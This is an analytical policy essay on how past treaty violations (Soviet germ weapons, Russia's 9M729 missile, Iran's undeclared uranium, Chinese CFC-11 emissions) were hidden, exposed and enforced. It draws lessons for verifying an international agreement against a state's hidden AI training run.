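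### Germ weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. Britain's draft included on-site checks, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed them, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its germ weapons programme. The programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities, some of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Several plants could begin making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order.

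The programme killed more than 60 of the Soviet Union's own citizens in 1979, in an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. American analysts suspected a leak from a weapons facility, while Moscow blamed tainted meat. The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to look at the evidence, and he doubted the leak theory, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. He later led the investigation that confirmed the leak.

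The United States was also accusing the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. Roberts writes that the United States failed to persuade many friendly governments, which concluded that they could not rely on American evidence. The United States was right when it formally accused the Soviet Union in 1984 of keeping a germ weapons programme, but its allies had a recent reason to doubt the accusation.

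Better evidence came in late October 1989, when the director of a Soviet research institute defected to Britain. The convention lets a party complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States and Britain instead protested directly to Moscow in March 1990. Over about the next 14 months, their leaders and senior officials raised the matter as many as 15 times. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied that it existed.

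Washington had held up START over an unfinished radar, but it signed the treaty in July 1991 with the Soviet germ weapons programme still running. Iklé's reasoning fits this well. Gorbachev was losing control of his country, Germany had just reunified, and Western governments had much to lose from a public quarrel. Because few people knew about the violation, those governments could choose to keep quiet about it. A could do the same about B's hidden run, and might well do so if a larger deal were close.

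Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to end it. That September Russia agreed to open its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled until the talks collapsed in 1996. American and European aid programmes did better at the civilian sites, where they paid for conversion and gained access in return. This is decent evidence for the managerial school's view that help works better than punishment, but only for institutes that needed the money.

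Leitenberg reported in 2014 that three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders. The U.S. State Department (2025) maintains that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it and still has an offensive programme. The United States last imposed sanctions over Russia's chemical and biological weapons activities in May 2024. Russian officials deny that an illegal programme ever existed.

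After the United States gave up its germ weapons in November 1969, American agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow that it was secretly keeping them, and continued the deception until 1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the deception did not influence the Soviet decision to cheat. Even so, a government that wrongly thinks its partner is cheating has a strong motive to cheat as well.

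### A missile tested in two halves

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001. According to the American government's account in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), Russia probably began secretly developing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s, and it started flight tests in 2008.

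Dan Coats, the head of US intelligence, explained in 2018 how Russia had disguised the tests. It flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles that would later go on ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. B could similarly divide one large training run into stages that each stayed below the limit, unless the agreement counted them together.

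The United States raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 and published its finding in 2014. It did not publicly name the missile until late 2017, presumably to protect its sources. This allowed Russia to say it did not know what the Americans were talking about. The treaty's joint commission could not decide anything without Russia's agreement.

The United States never claimed that the missile had harmed it. It put trade restrictions on two Russian companies in 2017, declared a material breach in 2018, and left the treaty in August 2019. Meanwhile, Russia moved from tests to full production and deployed several battalions. Russia still says the missile's range was lawful.

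The treaty ended, and Russia kept the missile. The United States had much less leverage than in the radar dispute, because Russia had said openly since at least 2004 that it wanted to change or end the treaty. Krepon guesses that Russia's generals wanted to recover weapons that Gorbachev had given away. Ford reports that over the same years Russia kept to the limits of New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. This suggests that Russia's compliance depended more on its interest in a treaty than on its general honesty. However, New START still had inspections, so better monitoring may explain part of the difference.

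### Iran's undeclared uranium

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The secret construction at Natanz did not clearly break the rules, because the version of the reporting rules that Iran then followed required it to describe a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. An AI agreement that required B to declare a data centre only shortly before the first training run would likewise let B build it in secret without clearly breaking the rules.

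Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency later found older and smaller breaches. Iran had imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it. It had also tested centrifuges with uranium at a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric. Iran kept inspectors from taking samples there until August 2003, by which time workers had substantially renovated the building. The inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium.

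In November 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iran had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material and activities. The agency did not need to show damage or a weapon to make this case, and it said it had so far found no evidence that the undeclared material and activities were linked to a weapons programme. Its board deplored the failures but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, despite the board's duty to report non-compliance.

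Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran in October 2003 to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections, and most of the International Atomic Energy Agency's board did not want to endanger the arrangement. Iran restarted uranium conversion in August 2005. The board formally found non-compliance the next month, by 22 votes to one with 12 abstentions. Iran resumed enrichment work in January 2006, and on 4 February the board voted 27 to three to report it to the Security Council. The first UN sanctions followed that December, more than four years after an Iranian exile group revealed the secret nuclear sites.

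Supporters of treaty bodies can fairly credit the procedure with a pause of about two years, which didn't require anyone to prove an injury. In 2007 American intelligence agencies also judged that Iran had stopped its weapon design work in the autumn of 2003, mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure. The invasion of neighbouring Iraq that spring may have been part of that pressure. But Iran installed thousands of centrifuges in the years after the referral, and the dispute later led to the snapback and the strikes of 2025.

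### A banned gas over eastern China

CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required developing countries, including China, to end almost all production of it by 2010. Old foam lawfully leaks CFC-11 for decades, so emissions alone are not a breach, but they should fall as the foam ages.

In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen. The team estimated from measurements at remote stations that the world had been emitting about 13,000 tonnes a year more since 2012 than in the previous decade, although governments were reporting almost no production. That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11 in their foam.

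In 2019 a second team, led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol, traced much of the increase to eastern China. Using air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan, the team found that the region had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The team could not locate the rest because few stations are close enough to other industrial regions.

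The illegal production might have delayed the ozone layer's recovery, but no government claimed a loss or imposed sanctions. The protocol's parties discussed the evidence at their annual meetings and asked for more information, but they never formally found China in breach. Chinese officials inspected more than a thousand foam companies, closed some illegal producers, and promised better monitoring.

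Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly 52,000 tonnes, close to the level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, some 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average. Up to 112,000 extra tonnes may remain in foam and equipment there and will leak out slowly, even after the violation has ended.

This case had the best result of the five and involved the least coercion. But it was an easy case for the Chinese government, which lost little by closing small foam factories and would have looked bad protecting them. The stations also did not need China's permission, because the gas blew across the border.

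### Why some violators gave way

| Case | Hidden for about | Exposed by | After exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 4 years | Satellite | Dismantling began after almost 7 years |
| Soviet germ weapons | 14 years | Defector, after earlier suspicions | Admission within about 3 years; military sites never opened |
| 9M729 missile | 5 years from the first flight test | US intelligence | Treaty ended after 6 years; missile kept |
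| Iran's nuclear work | 11 years from the unreported import | Exile group | Referral after 3½ years; enrichment continued |
| CFC-11 | 5 years | Air measurements | Emissions back to their earlier level in about a year |

None of the accusers tried to prove a loss. That supports the view that a breach alone justifies a complaint, and it counts against applying the trade rule to security treaties. The accused usually denied the facts or offered an innocent explanation, and none relied on the absence of harm. This suggests that A should prepare mainly for an argument about evidence.

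Harm still influenced who was willing to act. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, while East Asian members cared little about Iraq's. He concludes that cheating that does not endanger other parties may not bring together a coalition to enforce the rules. Even if a hundred states have the legal right to complain about B's hidden run, most may not act if they do not think the model could ever threaten them.

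The violators that conceded most either wanted something other governments could withhold or gained little from the breach. Gorbachev wanted the START treaty, Biopreparat's institutes wanted money, and Beijing did not need illegal foam. Russia no longer wanted the INF Treaty, so the threat to end it put little pressure on Moscow. Iklé predicted that sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and these cases mostly support his prediction.

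The treaty bodies did poorly where the accused country had to agree to their decisions, as in the two American-Soviet commissions. None of the treaties set a fixed consequence for a breach, so these cases cannot be used to test that approach. In four of the five cases, the response took years to build up, which is the kind of delay that supporters of fixed consequences want to avoid.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

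Five famous cases could be chosen to support almost any conclusion. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) studied the effects of treaties statistically in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched about 24,000 records for studies that measured what treaties had achieved, and found 224. Of these, 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combined their results and covered 53 treaties on subjects from trade to human rights and security.

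The studies measured different things, such as trade flows, child labour and pollution. To compare them, Hoffman and colleagues converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is roughly the size of an effect divided by the uncertainty in measuring it. They then checked whether treaties with complaint, oversight, transparency or enforcement mechanisms had better results.

Trade and finance treaties generally had their intended effects, while other treaties had no measurable effect on average. Among those other treaties, only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, give financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples. They advise governments that treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without such mechanisms.

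This finding is weaker evidence for firm penalties in an AI agreement than it seems, because it is an association and governments do not choose enforcement clauses at random. They may accept strong clauses mainly in treaties they already mean to keep, in which case the clauses would look effective even if they did nothing. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made a similar point about compliance with undemanding treaties.

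The review also defines enforcement broadly. Its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties. A Z-statistic can be high because an effect is large or because a study had a lot of data, so it is not a good guide to how much difference a clause makes. The lack of a link with complaint, oversight and transparency does not prove that these are useless, since the CFC-11 case involved little besides openness and complaint.

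Treaties also seemed to have larger effects when researchers measured from signature than from ratification or entry into force, which is evidence against a purely legal explanation. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour more than the later legal process does.

The review included only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty. It would also exclude an agreement between the United States and China.

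A June 2026 study from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre does include two-party treaties. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases and used inspectors from an institution in 4.9 per cent. Treaties with more members used institutional inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties.

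All ten clauses protecting satellites and other national technical means from interference were in two-party treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment. The ABM Treaty had a clause against interference, and a satellite found the Krasnoyarsk radar. Including similar protection in an AI agreement among many countries would therefore be new.

These figures describe the mechanisms negotiators wrote down, not which ones caught anyone. Several of the 99 come from the same treaty, so they are not 99 independent decisions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend that unusual patterns of computing automatically trigger an inspection, because states have tended not to demand challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector. The proposal is sensible, but none of the older treaties tested it on anything like a data centre.

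### What the record leaves out

All of this evidence comes from violations that somebody discovered. If B hides a run successfully, no researcher will count it, and the agreement will appear to have worked. When four violations have been exposed, there may have been only four, or there may have been 40 and the monitors missed the rest.

Much about the Soviet germ weapons programme remains secret even after its exposure. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that all the original documents on it are still classified and that its military officers have never admitted to it. Historians rely largely on scientists from the civilian side, who were not cleared to know about the highest decisions. If nobody had defected, the only evidence that the Soviet Union broke the convention might still be an unproven American accusation and an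 outbreak that Moscow blamed on contaminated meat.

Cases that were resolved privately are also missing from the record. If one state privately raises a suspicious site with another, and the other shuts it down the same week, neither has much reason to publicize it. The known cases therefore probably include too many long public disputes, which may make enforcement look less effective than it is.

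A treaty's design is also hard to separate from the power and interests of the states that designed it. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale, but the weak design may have been partly a result of the plan to cheat. The Soviet leadership approved the expansion of its biological weapons program while the treaty was still under negotiation, and a government planning to cheat would hardly have agreed to effective inspections. In three of the five cases, the violator was also the Soviet Union or Russia, which is a narrow basis for predicting how the United States or China would behave.

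### Why a hidden training run is a harder case

The most obvious difference is speed. Even the fastest of the five cases took about a year to put right, while B's run takes 23 days. The United States could tolerate almost seven years of argument about the Krasnoyarsk radar because the radar's abilities did not change in that time. If algorithms keep improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues use, the computation needed for a given level of AI ability would fall about 2,000-fold in seven years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the procedures chemical weapons inspectors adopted in 1997 still largely work, whereas AI abilities change every six to 24 months.

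Physical evidence is also scarcer. Uranium left particles in a renovated workshop in Tehran, but copying a model leaves no comparable trace.

Older treaties partly solved the problem of dual use. Sarin gas has no civilian purpose, as the Uppsala researchers point out, but the same computing cluster can train a medical model or a tool for cyberattacks. The ABM Treaty's negotiators had a similar problem with radars, so they prohibited them in certain locations, and nobody had to settle what a radar was for. The limit on unmonitored chips in the draft by Scher and colleagues works the same way.

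Private developers also make it harder to compare earlier treaties with an AI agreement. Ministries and armies ran most of the earlier violations. Only the CFC-11 case mainly involved private firms, which the Chinese government could close with little economic loss. A leading AI company may be one of the most valuable things a country has, so B's government would be more tempted to protect it. Inspectors' pay is a smaller problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so the companies under inspection could hire the inspectors away.

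But the same job market may help A. The Soviet Union kept its germ weapons programme largely secret for 14 years partly because its scientists could not easily leave. An engineer who worked on B's hidden run might be able to resign, move abroad and talk.
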